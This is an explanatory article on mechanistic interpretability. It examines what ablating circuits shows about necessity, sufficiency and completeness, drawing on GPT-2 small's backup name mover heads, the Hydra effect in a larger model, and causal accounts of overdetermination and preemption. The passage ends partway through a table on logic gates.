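# Self-repair and backup circuits: what ablating a known circuit does and does not show

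## Ablation, circuits, and the meaning of necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Self-repair in a language model is any change in later parts of the model that offsets the loss of an earlier part. Researchers came across it while testing explanations of how such models work. They usually pick out the components that seem to produce a behaviour, disable them while the model runs, and check whether the behaviour goes away. Sometimes it survives, or fades much less than the explanation predicted, because other components now supply part of what the disabled ones did. Disabling components is one of the main sources of evidence in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow.

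How much self-repair undermines an explanation of a behaviour depends on which of three claims is being made: that a group of components is enough to produce the behaviour, that the behaviour fails without the group, or that nothing outside the group matters. An experiment can support any one of these claims and leave the others open. Telling them apart requires some background on what the components are and what disabling them involves.

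### Components that add to a shared stream

A transformer, the architecture of the language models discussed here, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For each position in the sequence it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place. Each layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the vector, as it passes up through the layers, the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, the update at layer l is plain addition:

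z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, uses these weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the transformed result to the current position's stream. An MLP works on one position at a time, applying two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

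After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it for sentences that name two people and then describe one giving something to the other. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

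### What ablation replaces, and with what

Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run with a value meant to carry no information about the task, then letting the rest of the model compute as usual. It is difficult to choose a value that carries no such information.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This can remove more than the task information, because later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set matters. Theirs consisted of sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names. Every sentence in the task itself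 repeats one name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from a run on a different input. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) illustrate the advantage with a component whose outputs lie on a circle. The mean of those outputs is at the centre, where no real output falls, while a resampled value is always on the circle. Resampling is noisy, though. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the result varied considerably between prompts, although the average over all of them did remove the ablated layer's contribution.

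Unnatural replacement values can produce a false positive. When performance drops after an ablation, the model may have lost the component's contribution, or it may be processing inputs unlike anything it met in training. Rai and colleagues consider zero and random-noise ablation unreliable for this reason. Practice partly reflects this concern. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, warns that zero ablation is out of distribution by construction and suggests it only when no contrasting pair of inputs is available. Ablation can also produce a false negative, because a replacement that happens to resemble the original output removes very little.

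Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt also limits the test to what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Replacing a component's output with its output on "The Louvre is in" tests whether the component deals with the landmark, while using its output on an Italian version of the original sentence tests whether it deals with the language. Components that respond identically to the original and replacement prompts will look unimportant however much the model relies on them. An ablation result is therefore always relative to a set of prompts and a replacement, and Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that it does not establish how the model behaves outside the prompts tested.

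### Direct and total effect

Since components add to one stream, a component can influence the output along two kinds of route. Its own addition goes straight into the logits, and later components also take it as input and change their additions accordingly. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with definitions from the theory of causal inference. Write Y for the output on a given prompt:

- Total effect: Y with the component replaced and everything later free to respond, minus Y in the intact run.
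- Direct effect: Y with the component replaced and every other component held at its value from the intact run, minus Y in the intact run.

Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. To measure its direct effect, one can project its output onto the logits, because the logits are a sum of contributions once the final rescaling factor is fixed. Wang and colleagues used path patching instead. They ran the model on an original and an altered sentence, froze every attention head at its original value except the one under study, gave that head its value from the altered sentence, and recorded the change in the logits. Their method lets the MLPs recompute, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct. Logit projection excludes such routes, so an MLP's compensation for a lost head would count toward the head's direct effect under path patching but not under projection.

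The total effect of ablating a component can be smaller than its direct effect, because later components may compensate. McGrath and colleagues began by expecting the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also break later components that needed it as input. With the rescaling factor fixed, the drop in the output is the ablated component's own contribution plus whatever the later components lose. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits and the components after it contribute 1 between them. If ablating the head lowers their contribution to 0.4, the total drop is 2.6. If it raises their contribution to 2.4, the total drop is 0.6. The second case is self-repair, and an experimenter who looked only at the total effect would mistake an important head for a minor one.

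In the extreme case, an ablation has a total effect of zero. McGrath and colleagues build two toy models of this. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and the ablation sets x to 0. In the first model, f is 0 when x has its normal value and u otherwise, so f replaces the ablated x and the output stays at u. In the second, f is always −x, so it cancels x and the output is 0 with or without the ablation. In both models, the direct effect of the ablation is −u and the total effect is zero.

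Only the first model contains a backup component. In the second, a component opposes an upstream signal, and its opposition shrinks when the signal disappears. Weaker opposition produces a milder version of the same pattern. If f is −x/2, for example, the intact output is u/2. Ablating x then has a direct effect of −u and a total effect of −u/2, even though nothing has replaced x. The term "self-repair" covers all these cases, so it does not specify which mechanism is at work.

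### Four tests for a circuit

A circuit is a subset C of a model's components (heads, neurons or single parameters, depending on the study) that is said to carry out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues treat a model M as a graph of components and run a circuit alone by ablating everything in M outside C. They write F(X) for the average logit difference when only the components in X are left intact. F(C) is then the circuit's score on its own, F(M) is the unablated model's 3.56, and F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. The sign \ means "without", so M \ C is the model without the circuit.

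**Sufficiency**, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, asks that the circuit alone do about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

"Alone" needs qualifying. In that study, only attention heads were candidates for ablation, and the MLPs stayed intact. When all MLPs after the first layer were knocked out, the model could not do the task. A circuit of heads is therefore sufficient only given the MLPs. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) builds this kind of dependence into its definition, which calls a circuit sufficient if it produces the behaviour when added to some minimal network whose own behaviour is already understood. That network may be empty.

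**Necessity** asks that the behaviour disappear when the circuit does. Wang and colleagues have no separate formula for it. Chang and Bergen state it in words, as the requirement that ablating C from M remove the target behaviour, and in the same notation it becomes:

F(M \ C) is close to F(∅), the score of a model with nothing left to do the task.

**Completeness** asks for more. The circuit and the model should stay alike under damage, whichever part of the circuit is ablated from both. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score

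|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. Wang and colleagues motivate it with a model that runs two identical, separate circuits, C1 and C2, in parallel, either of which is enough for the answer. C1 alone passes the sufficiency test perfectly. Take K to be the whole of C1, though, and the circuit has nothing left while the model still has C2 and answers correctly, so the score is large.

**Minimality** guards against padding. For every component v in C there should be some subset K of the rest of C for which

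|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In words, v must make a difference to the circuit, if need be after other components have gone. Without that allowance the criterion would throw out every member of a redundant pair, since neither makes a difference while the other is present.

F is an average, so |F(M) − F(C)| can be small even if the circuit scores too high on half the prompts and too low on the other half. Researchers also have to judge what counts as "small"; Wang and colleagues report their scores as percentages of F(M). Other researchers prefer to compare the full probability distributions or the rate of correct answers.

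Sufficiency and necessity are special cases of completeness, each given by a choice of K. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the sufficiency test. If K is all of C, the score is |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, which is the necessity test. A complete circuit has a small score for every K, including these two, so it is sufficient. It is also necessary, provided F(∅) is low, which requires the ablation to remove what the task needs.

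Chang and Bergen draw the same conclusion from a slightly stricter definition, in which a complete circuit must contain every parameter that affects the behaviour under at least one ablation of the model. The definitions differ when two components outside C cancel each other exactly. These components don't change the incompleteness score, because K contains only parts of C, so the model side of the comparison always includes both. Chang and Bergen's definition still requires the circuit to include them, since ablating one exposes the effect of the other.

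### A circuit that passes two tests and fails the third

The implication does not run backwards. Take a model with three parts, A, B1 and B2, which scores 3 when A and at least one of the Bs are intact and 0 otherwise. A researcher proposes the circuit C = {A, B1}. On its own it scores 3, the same as the full model, so it is sufficient. Ablating it leaves only B2, which scores 0, so it is necessary. It is even minimal, since removing either member from the circuit takes its score from 3 to 0. Completeness requires trying all four subsets:

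| K, ablated from both | Left of the circuit | F(C \ K) | Left of the model | F(M \ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B1 | 3 | A, B1, B2 | 3 | 0 |
| A | B1 | 0 | B1, B2 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | A | 0 | A, B2 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B1 | nothing | 0 | B2 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the sufficiency test and the bottom row is the necessity test, and the circuit passes both. The third row gives an incompleteness score of 3, as large as the behaviour itself. The behaviour should collapse without B1 if the proposed circuit is, as claimed, the whole mechanism, but ablating B1 alone in the model changes nothing.

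The circuit passed the necessity test because it contains A. Both routes to the answer run through A, so any set that contains A is necessary, whether or not it also contains B1. The test therefore doesn't show that B1 contributes. The circuit is also not unique, since {A, B2} passes and fails the same tests. Ablating the parts one at a time would suggest that only A matters, because the score stays at 3 when either B1 or B2 is removed alone. Only ablating B1 and B2 together shows that the model's answer depends on at least one of them.

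These scores also cannot show what B2 does in the intact model. B1 and B2 may both contribute all along, with either being enough, or B2 may be a backup component, which matters little in the intact model and much more once another component is ablated. F measures only the output under each ablation, and both arrangements give the same table of scores.

With three parts, the whole table fits on a page. But the circuit Wang and colleagues propose for GPT-2 small has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets even if each head counts as a single unit, and testing each one requires a run over a dataset. They instead tested random subsets, then whole groups of heads with the same function, then subsets built one component at a time to make the score as bad as possible. Sampling can prove a circuit incomplete by finding a single bad K, like the one above, but it can't prove a circuit complete,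 because an untested subset could still be bad.

### Other uses of the same words

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, quote the incompleteness score but do not use it, arguing that sampling too few subsets makes it unreliable. They instead measure "completeness" by removing the whole circuit from the model and seeing how far performance falls. This is the test in the bottom row of the table, which this section calls necessity. It is more practical to run, but it counts {A, B1} as complete because it leaves out the only row in which that circuit fails.

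"Sufficient" has a second sense. Researchers can overwrite parts of a clean run with values from a corrupted one (noising), or run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore selected components to their values from the clean prompt (denoising). Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it, and *reward-lens* labels its two modes the same way. Neither result implies the other. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that denoising can pick out components that are sufficient but unnecessary because of redundancy.

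A component can also restore a behaviour that it could not produce alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" forward one position, and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Denoising the neuron is enough to restore the answer, because the restored activation already includes the information the head copied. The test behind F(C) would ablate the head, so the neuron alone would fail to produce the answer. The meaning of "sufficient" in a paper therefore depends on which of these experiments was run.

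### Necessity and the size of the circuit

Ablating an entire model removes any behaviour it has. The whole model is therefore necessary for everything it does and, as Chang and Bergen observe, also sufficient. Its incompleteness score is zero for every K because the circuit and the model are the same. Only the minimality criterion rules out the whole model as a circuit. Any large set of components has the same problem to a lesser degree. Ablating more components is more likely to remove the behaviour, but its removal then provides less evidence about where it came from.

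Even a small set of parameters can be necessary for nearly everything a model does. Chang and Bergen looked for the parameters that let a model predict the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings are enough to produce predictions that closely track simple word-pair statistics. Ablating such sets badly damages language modelling in general. This would presumably impair any specific skill too, but that wouldn't show that the set is the circuit for that skill. In the ideal form of their definition of necessity, the ablated model therefore loses the target behaviour but keeps its other abilities. A report that ablation removed a behaviour is much stronger evidence when it also shows that other behaviours remained.

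### The two claims

With these definitions, two statements that often travel together come apart.

The dependence claim, or completeness, is that the behaviour depends only on C, so the parts of the model outside C make no difference to it, whichever parts of C are removed. This requires F(M \ K) to stay close to F(C \ K) for every subset K of C. A single subset for which the two values differ greatly refutes the claim, but confirming it outright would require testing every subset.

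The removal claim is that removing C removes the behaviour, meaning that F(M \ C) is close to F(∅). The useful version also requires that the model otherwise still works. This is necessity, and a single joint ablation of C tests it directly for the prompts and replacement values the experimenter chose.

The dependence claim entails the removal claim if the ablation is strong enough to bring F(∅) down, but the reverse does not hold. For example, ablating {A, B1} abolishes the behaviour, even though B2 can do B1's job whenever A is left intact. Sufficiency entails neither claim. In the model with two parallel circuits, C1 reproduces the behaviour in full, but the behaviour doesn't depend on C1, and removing C1 changes nothing.

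## Backup name mover heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in GPT-2 small by accident. In 2022 they disabled three attention heads that appeared to write the model's answer, and the answer barely changed. A year later McGrath and colleagues found a related effect in a model with 7 billion parameters and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Researchers who disagree about what self-repair means for circuit research generally accept both sets of measurements.

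### A circuit for picking the right name

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification. In the example of Mary and John, John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the model must produce the name that occurs only once. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, using a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%.

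A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues propose that the model does this with 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. The abstract in the conference listing gives 28 heads, but the paper names 26. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both heads and layers counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the proposed circuit |
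|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
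| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute to the answer mainly when the name movers are missing |

They built this list by working backwards from the output, first using path patching to measure each head's direct effect at the last position. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise.

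Two further checks supported the label "name mover" for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote it (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also took the model's early representation of a name and passed it through each head's weights, as if the head were attending to that name alone. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

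This is strong evidence about what the three heads do in the intact model, but none of it comes from removing a head and testing whether the model still answers correctly. One would naturally expect the model to fail without these heads.

### Removing the name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed some. To check, they mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

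They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, replacing each remaining head's direct contribution and measuring how much the logit difference changed. Ranking the heads a second time separates those that matter in the intact model from those that matter after the ablation. Heads that had contributed only slightly to the correct answer now contributed the most.

The negative name movers also lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it. The overall drop was therefore small both because some heads contributed more and because others opposed them less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later treated that weaker opposition as a self-repair mechanism in its own right.

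Wang and colleagues took the heads that now contributed positively and excluded those that already belonged to another class, such as the S-inhibition heads. They kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and named them backup name movers. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary and say the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The count of eight therefore depends on the cut-off, and heads with smaller effects may also have compensated.

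The eight heads had not all been doing the same thing before the knockout:

- Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behaved much like name movers, both in where they attended and in what they wrote.
- Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", and copied both.
- One (11.2) attended more to the first "John" and copied that name, which favours the wrong answer.
- One (9.7) attended to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying the subject, whereas the appendix reports that it writes negatively.

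The paper's introduction says backup name mover heads move the correct name only after the regular name movers are ablated, but its appendix reports that the heads that contributed most after the ablation already had a slight positive effect before it. Wang and colleagues left open why and how the heads changed.

The rest of the circuit looks less redundant. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues left the name movers alone and overwrote the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with values that carried the wrong information about which name was repeated and where. They let all later heads respond to the change. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. This intervention is harsher than an ablation because it replaces the true signal with a false one instead of only removing it. Still, the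 model can answer well without the name movers, but it reverses its answer when given a misleading signal about which name to write.

The same pattern appears in the isolated circuit, where everything outside the 26 heads is ablated. Removing the three name movers from it leaves a logit difference of 2.11, while removing the four S-inhibition heads leaves 0.24. In the previous section's three-part example, the S-inhibition heads would roughly correspond to A, which both routes need, and the name movers to B1.

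### Sufficient, but not complete

With everything else ablated, the 26-head circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. By the test in the previous section, the circuit is close to sufficient.

The figure of 87% depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses this circuit as its case study and finds that measured faithfulness is highly sensitive to such choices, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but evaluated it by ablating components. Their paper also contains two baselines for the intact circuit, 3.10 and, in the appendix table behind the minimality test, 2.62. Scores from that table are therefore best compared with each other.

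In their first completeness tests, Wang and colleagues found only small incompleteness scores for ten random subsets and for each class of heads as a whole, so the circuit looked complete at that point.

A greedy search, which adds one head at a time to the set K, gave a different result. At each step, the search, described in the appendix, draws ten heads at random from those not yet in K and adds the one whose removal changes the circuit's score most. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the sets on which the circuit and the model differed most. The largest incompleteness score was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sufficiency score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.

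The search could have missed sets with a larger gap between circuit and model, because each step follows the change in the circuit's own score instead of that gap. The gap is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the circuit or the model scored higher. Most likely the model kept answering while the circuit failed, because the model still had its other 118 heads.

The circuit fails the completeness test badly even though it includes eight backup heads. Wang and colleagues chose those heads only by how they responded when the three name movers were knocked out together, and including them helps the circuit imitate the model in that case. Completeness also requires the circuit to match the model when any other combination of its 26 heads is removed, and Wang and colleagues report no comparable search for heads that compensate for the loss of, for example, the induction heads.

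The appendix lists four of the sets that the greedy search found. Sorted by class, they are:

| Heads in the set | Previous token | Induction | Name mover | Negative name mover | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2, 4.11 | 5.5 | none | 10.7 | none |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.5, 5.8 | 9.6, 9.9 | none | none |
| 6 | 4.11 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 8.6 (S-inhibition) |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 3.0 (duplicate token), 11.2 (backup) |

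The set with four heads contains no regular name mover, so having too few name mover backups is unlikely to explain its score. All four sets include at least one induction head and one previous token head, so the circuit may leave out components that help the model detect the repeated name. Four examples are too few to settle this, and Wang and colleagues found the sets hard to interpret because each mixes several classes of heads.

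### A smaller circuit that scores better

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It consists of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It leaves out the backup and negative name movers.

The naive circuit's logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full 26-head circuit, so by sufficiency alone it is the better explanation. But it stops matching the model when heads are removed. Without the name movers, the naive circuit has no class of heads left to write the answer, while the model loses only 5% of its logit difference. Removing random subsets of heads or whole classes showed large gaps of this kind for the naive circuit, but only small ones for the full circuit.

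Omitting the backups did not hurt the circuit's result on the sufficiency test because the name movers were present throughout. Leaving out the negative name movers may even have helped. In the appendix table, removing those two heads raises the full circuit's score to 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the intact model. A circuit without them can therefore lack some heads that support the correct answer and still score close to the intact model, because the omissions offset each other.

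Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. Adding the backup and negative heads fixed the failures the researchers knew about but didn't make the circuit complete. The tests that the larger circuit passed were too easy to reveal this.

The minimality results show how much the backups contribute inside the isolated circuit. After the three name movers are removed, removing 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 one after another lowers the score from 2.11 to 0.81. The other two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, change it by only 0.04 each, even though 9.0 is one of the four that most resemble name movers.

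In the same table, removing head 9.6 after 9.9 and 10.0 raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. Minimality uses the absolute change in score, so 9.6 still counts as a useful member. An experimenter who saw only this step would conclude that 9.6 works against the correct answer, even though path patching in the intact model shows that it is one of the three main heads supporting that answer. The step does not show which of the remaining heads responded.

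### From heads to whole layers

Wang and colleagues had studied one narrow task in a small model and asked whether such compensation occurs elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues found it while trying to automate ablation studies, which led them to look at how a model changes as an experimenter removes one part after another. They used a 32-layer language model with the design and training setup of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the compensation was caused by dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

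McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball".

Their experiment differs from the GPT-2 one in two ways that affect how the results compare. They ablated a whole attention or MLP layer at the last token, rather than individual heads. They also measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranks first, minus the average logit across the vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the logits of the correct name and one particular wrong name.

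McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of each layer's importance. The unembedding-based measure projects the layer's output onto the logits, which approximates the layer's direct effect. The ablation-based measure is the layer's total effect under resample ablation, averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

The ablation-based measure was smaller than the other for most prompts and layers, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would poorly predict their ranking by the other.

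To find out where the difference arose, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, projected every layer's output onto the logits again, and compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, which contributed heavily to the predicted token. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

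This localised response has two possible explanations. Later layers may not have depended on whatever else layer 18 computed, or layer 20 may have supplied that as well as the missing contribution to the logits. McGrath and colleagues say that deciding between the two would take more detailed experiments that ablate several layers together. They also describe their individual examples as largely anecdotal, which is why they then measured every layer across the whole dataset.

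### Late MLPs that erase less

The later MLP layers also responded to the ablation, but differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the score of the token that the attention layers promote, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When they removed an attention layer that promoted the token, the MLPs kept roughly the same pattern across layers but lowered the token's score less.

The two toy functions in the previous section are simplified versions of these two responses. In the real model, layer 20 comes closest to the first function, which replaces the ablated x, and the late MLPs come closest to the second, which cancels x.

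The real MLPs cancel only part of what they receive. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates this partial erasure with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that adds −0.7x. If ablating the early component also reduces the later one's contribution to zero, the logit drops by only 0.3x. By the usual accounting, 70% of the loss has been repaired, but nothing has replaced the lost component, as in the −x/2 example of the previous section.

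### How much comes back

To measure the response across the whole dataset, McGrath and colleagues defined a compensatory effect. For each prompt and each ablated layer, they added up how much the direct effects of the later layers changed:

compensatory effect = sum over later attention layers of (direct effect after − direct effect before) + the same sum over later MLP layers

When an attention layer is ablated, the second sum includes the MLP in the same layer, because that MLP comes after attention in their model. They then plotted the compensatory effect against the ablated layer's original direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line for each layer. The slope estimates how much of the lost contribution the later layers make up, so a slope of 1 would mean full restoration.

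The relation between a layer's direct contribution to the logits and the response of later layers depends strongly on depth. Ablating an early attention layer damages the output a lot, but almost none of that damage comes from losing the layer's direct contribution, so later layers have little of it to offset. Very late layers write directly to the logits, but few layers remain after them to respond. For layers in between, the larger the ablated layer's contribution to the token's logit, the larger the response.

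The fit was tightest at layer 23, where the compensatory effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. That figure measures how predictable the size of the response was, not how much of the loss was restored. The slope measures the amount restored, and it was below 1 for every layer past layer 13. Near the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, McGrath and colleagues estimate that the later layers together restored about 70% of the reduction in the token's logit.

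That estimate combines larger contributions from other attention layers with weaker erasure by MLPs. Attention accounts for much more of the response when the ablated layer is early. By layer 22 the MLPs' response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLPs erasing less. So the tightest fit in the study is not evidence that other attention layers take over, even though it appears under the heading of the Hydra effect.

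The mix may well differ between models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a larger role for attention in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. When ten heads were zero-ablated, increased contributions from later attention supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more heads ablated, attention contributed at least twice as much as the other component response the study measured.

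McGrath and colleagues concede that "Hydra effect" is not quite an accurate name. The mythical Hydra came back stronger after each cut, but in the language model sometimes only one head becomes more important, and on average the output still falls after an ablation. They consider this good for ablation experiments because incomplete compensation leaves some signal to detect.

### What the measurements establish

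Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small needs the three name mover heads by replacing their outputs. On their sentences, and with their replacement values, the model still scored the correct name above the other one. The same study gives good evidence that these heads write the correct name in the intact model, so a component can be a main source of a behaviour without being necessary for it.

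The evidence about the 26-head circuit is more mixed. The circuit comes close to reproducing the behaviour on its own, but the greedy search shows that it is incomplete. The completeness tests used the empty set, random subsets, whole classes of heads and sets found by greedy search. None removed all 26 heads from the model at once, so the paper does not directly test whether the behaviour disappears without the full circuit. The 5% drop came from ablating three heads, and it does not show that the model would also withstand the loss of the other 23.

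McGrath and colleagues establish that in this model, on factual prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer often understates what the layer contributes directly. They did not propose a circuit, so their results don't bear directly on whether any particular circuit is sufficient, necessary or complete. Restoring 70% of a logit also doesn't mean that the model still gives the right answer 70% of the time. The measure subtracts the average logit across the vocabulary, so a competing token's logit could have risen as well. The experiment treats each layer as a unit, so it cannot show whether the same heads compensate from one prompt to the next, which they list as an open question.

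As Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, both teams identified the compensating components by ablating something and then looking for components whose contribution changed. Comparing only an intact run with an ablated run cannot show whether a component switched on when the loss occurred or had been responding all along to the same signal in proportion to the signal's strength.

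## The case that ablation leaves necessity unproven

GPT-2 small still answered correctly after Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that write its answer. Some researchers take this as a sign that ablation is a weak method. Removing a component and looking for a change is a test of causation that philosophers know misses some causes. If the objection holds, ablation can show that a circuit contributes to a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends only on that circuit.

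### Causes that a single removal misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the reasoning behind ablation to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. Ablation tests the second condition. Lewis later noted that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

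Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks strike together, and either one alone would have broken it. If either person had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the counterfactual test neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and so keeps another from acting.

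An observer cannot distinguish the two cases by removing throws, because in both the bottle survives only if nobody throws. The observer has to watch the rocks in flight. In a language model, the equivalent is to measure what each component contributes during a run with nothing ablated.

Mueller imagines a case of overdetermination in which two neurons feed a third, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings the third close to its ceiling, so removing one changes little. The two may have different functions. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, and on prompts about countries both would drive a neuron that predicts country names. More varied prompts could separate them, but on a narrow dataset, ablating them one at a time would miss both.

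He classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The name movers correspond to Suzy's rock. While they write the answer, some mechanism suppresses the contribution of the backup heads, which write it when the name movers are ablated. The analogy is imperfect because the strongest backups already contributed a little in the intact model.

Mueller also argues that a simple ablation would reveal the preempting component and miss only the backup. This is true when the backup is partial, but with a perfect backup both would look unimportant. Even the 5% drop from ablating the name movers would have given Wang and colleagues little reason to examine those heads if they had not already found them by their direct effects.

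Mueller considers preemption the easier problem, because an experimenter can ablate the components already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. Under overdetermination, no component stands out at the start, so the experimenter doesn't know which to ablate first, and a large model has too many combinations of components to test them all.

Missing some causes matters even if the search finds most of them, he argues, because the misses may not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will under-report those kinds in particular. Unlike a throw, which either happens or doesn't, a component contributes by degrees, so even a redundant one might show some effect when ablated. But researchers usually include a component in a circuit only if its effect exceeds a threshold, and a redundant component's effect can easily fall below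 it.

He concedes more on the facts. When he wrote, nobody had documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that the contributions of several components would usually add up, so each would have its own effect that an experimenter could find.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues use logic gates to work out which causes a given search will miss. A gate consists of a receiving component and the components that send it input. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all of its senders. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough, and in an ADDER gate, each contributes its own share.

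Their toy model has two attention heads, A1 and A2, which each output 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. (In the ADDER version A2 outputs 1.5.) The receiver applies a function to the sum of the two outputs, x:

| Gate | Receiver's output | Both intact | A1 ablated | A2 ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
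| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

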